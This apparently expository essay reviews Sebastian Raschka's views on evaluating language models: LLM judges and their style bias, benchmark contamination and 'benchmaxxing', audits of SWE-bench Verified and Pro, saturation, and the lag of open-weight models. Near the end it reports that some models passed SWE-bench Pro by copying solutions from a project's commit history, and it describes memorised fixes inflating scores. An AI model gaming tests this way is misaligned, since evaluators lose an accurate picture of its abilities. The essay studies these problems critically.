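The people agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.801. Raschka's judge reached 0.765 with them, close enough for Han and colleagues to place it in the top group, along with 26 others. His choice was therefore reasonable for this kind of task, although he uses a different scale and prompt. The results give less support to his advice that strong models, such as GPT-5, make good judges. The chat version of GPT-5 reached only 0.720, and gpt-oss-120b reached 0.756, slightly below the smaller gpt-oss model. Very small models did fail, however, and one with a billion parameters agreed with people barely more than chance would predict. These figures all come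 from factual questions with reference answers, so they don't measure how well a judge grades an essay.

Raschka warns that judges share some of the voters' weaknesses, including a bias toward certain styles. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured this bias by giving five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the formatted answer, minus the share in which it preferred the plain one. A judge that ignored formatting would score 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.40 and GPT-4o scored only 0.10. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted answer only 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for the four biased judges. The human sample is small and newer models have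 replaced these judges, but the gap is large. The order of the two answers, which is well known to have influenced older judges, made almost no difference.

He also warns that the score depends heavily on the judge and the rubric. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) supports both points. The first judge, GPT-5.4, approved too many suggestions for improving websites and apps. Adding a one-sentence instruction to be conservative raised its agreement with people from a kappa of 0.40 to 0.48. Replacing GPT-5.4 with the newer GPT-5.5 raised kappa to 0.59, still below the 0.72 that people reached with one another.

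Finally, Raschka warns that judges are less reproducible than fixed benchmarks. In his own program, he sets the temperature, which controls randomness in the model's word choice, to zero and fixes the starting point of the random number generator. This isn't always enough. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a study of stereotypes in language models, ran GPT-5.4-mini as a judge twice on the same 200 answers at a temperature of zero. The judge gave the same classification both times for 193 answers and the same decision about stereotypes for 188. Changes in 3.5% to 6% of judgments hardly matter when one model is far ahead, but they could reverse the ranking of two close models.

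A judge can score consistently and still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes earlier work in which two small judges gave very consistent scores that bore little relation to human ratings. It also cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families matched human ratings better than one large judge. In the comments, Raschka similarly suggests combining judges from different families and perhaps varying the rubric.

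### Judging the steps

Process reward models score the steps that lead to an answer, so a good one would give a low score to the step that crosses out the sixes in the 16/64 example. Raschka calls these models "step-level judges" and says developers use them mainly for training, where they can reward good steps as well as good results. Process reward models are hard to train reliably at scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, used verifiers instead when it trained its reasoning model R1.

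### Combining the methods

Raschka doesn't think any one method is best. He recommends using several and reading the results together, and he plots them on a radar chart with one axis for each method. A high multiple-choice score suggests broad knowledge, and a high verifier score suggests the model also gets technical answers right. If the same model does badly with judges and voters, it may have trouble expressing what it knows, and Raschka would consider further training on human preferences. He adds that testers should include tasks from their own field, ideally with private data.

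The profile is easier to interpret when the scores disagree for the reason he gives. A low score from a judge could also mean that the model writes plain prose and the judge scores bullet points higher. A tester can check this by having people grade a sample of the same answers. That fits Raschka's reply to a reader who asked where human evaluation belongs among the four methods. He wrote that people, besides voting on most leaderboards, are there for "overseeing and evaluating the evaluations". He also said that LLM judges grew out of human ones because human grades are harder to collect, and that the results are arguably more reproducible than human grading. This doesn't contradict his warning that LLM judges are less reproducible than fixed benchmarks.

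Another reader asked whether the four methods are enough for "deep research" tasks, in which an AI agent searches papers or databases over many steps. Raschka called them "necessary but not sufficient". In a literature search, he would put more weight on invented facts and sources, and measure precision and recall. If 20 relevant papers exist and the agent lists 10, of which 8 are relevant and 2 are made up, its precision is 80% (8 of 10) and its recall is 40% (8 of 20). He would use an LLM judge for part of this work.

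LM Arena has since begun to rank agents too. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, uses data from real tasks, such as whether users download the resulting files or have to correct the agent. It also measures how often an agent's commands fail. Arena first counted these failures with simple rules, but the rules sometimes flagged correct tests and empty searches as failures, and in October 2026 Arena replaced them with an LLM judge.

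## Contaminated benchmarks and what scores can show

### Benchmaxxing

A developer who knows how a test works can raise a model's score without making the model more useful. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka (2025) chose "benchmaxxing" as his word of the year, by which he means a strong focus on raising benchmark scores, sometimes until the score becomes the goal and no longer reflects general ability.

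Raschka describes two ways benchmark scores can become inflated. Test material can get into the training text, on purpose or by accident, or developers can optimize the model directly for its test scores.

Developers can optimize directly for a benchmark without any leaked questions. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*, a January conversation with Raschka, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI describes one common form. Developers take small samples from sources such as GitHub, Reddit and Wikipedia, mix them in different proportions, train a small model on each mix, and test it. They then use linear regression to estimate which mix gives the best scores. Lambert says the best mix changes a lot if the tests change. In RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture for his course, he says every training decision rests on benchmark numbers,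 including which version of the model to release.

Choosing a mix of training data by its benchmark scores reuses the test set, as Raschka warned against in 2018, but on a much larger scale. It is also ordinary engineering, and it improves the model if the tests cover what users need. The risk is that a mix chosen for competition mathematics leaves out text that would have helped with an untested skill, such as translation.

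Raschka's main example is Meta's Llama 4. It scored extremely well on many established benchmarks, but people who tried it found it much less useful than the scores suggested. He doesn't say which route explains the gap. Meta directly optimized one version for LM Arena's voters, but LM Arena is a leaderboard, so this can't explain the high scores on fixed benchmarks.

### When a ranking survives

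Raschka thinks inflated scores used to do less harm. He points to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, a 2019 paper by Benjamin Recht and colleagues. Researchers had for years compared image classifiers on the public test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. When Recht and colleagues tried existing classifiers on a new test set, the scores fell but the ranking largely held, so the old scores were still a good way to choose a classifier. With language models, Raschka says, the numbers are "no longer trustworthy indicators" of performance.

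A simple formula, which is not his, shows when contamination changes a ranking. If a model has memorized a share m of the questions and would answer a share a of the others correctly, its score is m + (1 − m)a. The table compares two models that would score 70% and 60% on questions they had never seen:

| Questions memorized | Score of model A | Score of model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 60% |
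| 25% by both models | 77.5% | 70% |
| 30% by model B only | 70% | 72% |

When two models are equally contaminated, both scores rise and the gap narrows, but the stronger model stays ahead. The weaker model can come first if it is more contaminated than the other. The ImageNet classifiers had mostly learned from the same training images, so large differences in exposure were unlikely. Each language model developer, however, collects its own training text, and in the interview Raschka calls the contents one of the most closely guarded secrets in the field.

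Raschka says rankings are also less informative now because an image classifier has one job, while people use a language model to translate, summarize, write code and solve mathematics problems. A ranking that is correct for one of these tasks may not hold for the others.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he believes they are broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway. The ImageNet result suggests one possible reason, which is that researchers who adopt whichever method ranks higher will improve their models even if every score is too high, as long as the ranking is right.

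### What he adds on contamination

In the interview, Raschka says the biggest problem is that outsiders don't know what is in the training data. He doesn't think developers usually intend to cheat, since the training data may simply have included the test. He thinks the only fair test is a benchmark newer than the model's training data.

Raschka and Lambert disagree about how to interpret one of Raschka's experiments. Raschka trained the base version of Qwen3 using rewards from a verifier, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 15% to 50% in 50 training steps, which took a few minutes. He concludes that the model can't have learned much mathematics that quickly, so the training must have unlocked knowledge it already had. Lambert replies that Qwen is a poor model for testing this, because its developers seem to have trained it on problems almost identical to those in MATH. He says that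 if someone changes the numbers in such a problem but keeps the words, the model writes an answer with many correct decimal places. He takes this as a sign that it was trained on similar problems with answers from a calculating tool.

Lambert's point also weakens Raschka's earlier check for memorization, which used 50 new problems in the style of MATH-500. A model that had practiced on close variants of MATH would do well on both sets, so the check can rule out memorized answers but not this kind of practice.

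### Scores as thresholds

Raschka still considers benchmarks necessary and uses them as thresholds. He concludes that a model scoring below some level is not good, but when two models both score above it, he does not conclude that one is much better than the other. The threshold is useful because benchmaxxing pushes scores up, so it can't explain a low one. However, a faulty scoring method can produce a low score, as his own MMLU results show.

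Beyond that, he sees no solution except trying models in practice and constantly making new benchmarks. His October 2025 guide also recommends private data from the tester's own field. No developer can have trained on questions that have never left the tester's computer, but testing a model through a company's website or programming interface sends the questions to that company. In a live discussion from February 2026, transcribed in StationLM's *[LIVE] Anthropic Distillation & How Models Cheat (SWE-Bench Dead)* (2026), Raschka points out that such data is never fully private.

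### SWE-bench Verified

The speakers in that discussion also talked about the failure of SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of whether models can fix problems in real software. Its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report of a problem and the code as it stood before a programmer fixed it. Its solution must pass two sets of hidden tests, one to check that the problem is gone and the other to check that the rest of the program still works.

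OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers remove flawed tasks from an older benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using it. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It had at least six software engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

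They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task didn't describe. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three problems at once, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

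The 59.4% refers to the 138 audited tasks, which models often failed. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, 362 of which the audit did not cover. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The top score was 80.9%, which left little room for real improvement.

OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't clearly ask for, but the model's written reasoning named the parameter and roughly which later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question the chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. OpenAI doesn't report how many, so the audit proves that tasks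 leaked but not how much this raised each model's score.

The two faults make each other worse. A model that has never seen the original fix is unlikely to guess the name "get_annotation", but a model that remembers the fix can pass, so near the top of the scale the test rewards memory. The 31 nearly impossible tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the top score had gained in six months. Memory may not explain every pass on these tasks, but a difference of 6.2 points could easily change the order of the leading models, though it would not make a model that scores 30% look as good as one that scores 80%. The audit therefore supports Raschka's distrust of small differences and his use of scores as thresholds.

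In the live discussion, Raschka explains how such leaks happen by accident. Programmers copy open-source projects or include parts of them in their own, so a model developer that excludes the original project from the training data can still pick up the fix from a copy. He finds it striking that a model can repeat a text almost perfectly after seeing it only once or twice in training.

### The replacement

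OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks. It later withdrew this advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while software engineers found 249 (34.1%). Another audit, in the post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

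Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests let incomplete solutions pass. This was the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. Their counts leave 23% to 25% of all tasks with other faults. If no model could solve those, the highest possible score would be about 77%, but the best model reached 80.3%. So either the audit was too strict, or models passed some of these tasks by guessing, remembering or copying.

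The Decoder reports in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from a project's commit history, the record of past changes to its code. This differs from contamination because the answers were in the test environment, not in the training data. A new benchmark can avoid the problem of memorized answers for a while, but it needs as much checking as the old one.

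### Saturation is a different problem

A benchmark can also become less useful even when every score on it is correct. If the five best models all truly answer 95% of the questions correctly, the test can't tell them apart, which is called saturation. Inflated scores are a separate problem, because a contaminated benchmark can still show large differences between models but rank them in the wrong order.

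Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks. They divided the difference between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get a ratio R. Their saturation index, exp(−R²), is 1 when the two scores tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks, the index was at least 0.7, which they call high saturation.

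That count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. The index uses the formula in Raschka's 2018 paper but replaces the number of questions with its square root. This keeps a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, but it treats a test of 500 questions as though it had about 22. If the best model scores 80% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 78%, the index is 0.97, or very high saturation, while the ordinary formula would give 0.55, which is only moderate. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the ordinary formula, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18.3% of them remained in the same one of five categories.

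The study also looked for features that might slow saturation. Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age, but the groups differed in age overall, so the effect is hard to isolate. High saturation was somewhat more common in benchmarks more than five years old (54.5%) than in those less than two years old (42.9%), though the difference could be due to chance.

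Keeping the test data private made no measurable difference, and Akhtar and colleagues advise against relying on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so each one changes that group's rate by 25 percentage points. Even a firmer result would not contradict Raschka's advice to use private data. Secrecy is meant to prevent memorized answers, and it can do that even if scores converge because the models have really improved.

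### How far open-weight models trail

Raschka still uses benchmark scores. In his 3 December post *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), he measures in days how far open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones. He uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale. The firm's better-known Intelligence Index is less suitable for comparisons over time because its tests change from version to version.

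For each major open-weight model, he takes the day its weights became public and looks back to the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had an equal or higher score. The number of days between the two is the lag at release. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. The two current leaders are Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model:

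| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Amazon Ergo |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 337 | 323 |
| First proprietary model at that level | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5 |
| Weights became public | 4 November | 1 December |
| Lag at release | 64 days | 175 days |
| Lag on 3 December | 93 days | 177 days |

Kimi's lag grew from 64 to 93 days because 29 days passed between its release and Raschka's post. It would have grown by the same amount even if no company had released anything in that time. The lag at release measures how quickly an open-weight model caught up with an earlier score, while the later figure measures how old that level of performance was when Raschka posted.

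The figures for 3 December are better for comparing the two models. At release their lags differed by 111 days, but 27 of those days come from Ergo's later release. The other 84 days are the time between when the two Claude models reached these scores, which is the gap of about three months that Raschka reports between the Chinese and American leaders.

The best proprietary score rises in steps, so a small change in an open-weight model's score can change its lag by weeks or months if the score crosses a step. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

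The year before, he had warned that two models above the same threshold are not necessarily equally good or correctly ranked. This method is in some tension with that warning, because measuring a lag in days treats equal scores as equal ability. If open-weight developers trained more heavily for the tests than proprietary developers did, their models would reach a given score too early, and the method would underestimate the lag.

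An analysis from earlier in 2026 used 17 benchmarks to measure how many months passed between the first proprietary model to reach a given score and the first open-weight one. The gap was roughly four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten on eight private ones. One would expect this difference if open-weight developers filtered test questions out of their training data less carefully than proprietary developers did, or tuned their models more closely to public tests. The analysis used a method close to Raschka's, and both give a lag of about 4.3 months for DeepSeek-R1.

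Contamination may not explain the whole gap between open-weight and proprietary models on private benchmarks. Testers often run open-weight models on other companies' servers to keep private questions from the models' developers, and faults in those servers sometimes lower the scores. Several of the private benchmarks are also not entirely private. OpenAI had access to part of one, which may have helped proprietary models and widened the gap.

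Raschka's figure of 93 days is therefore accurate for the index he used, but it doesn't give the lag for every kind of work. The earlier analysis covers older models, so its ranges can't be used to correct his number directly. But they show that the choice between public and private tests can nearly double the lag, a larger difference than the 29 days between Kimi's two figures. Reporting a separate lag for each kind of test would show that uncertainty.
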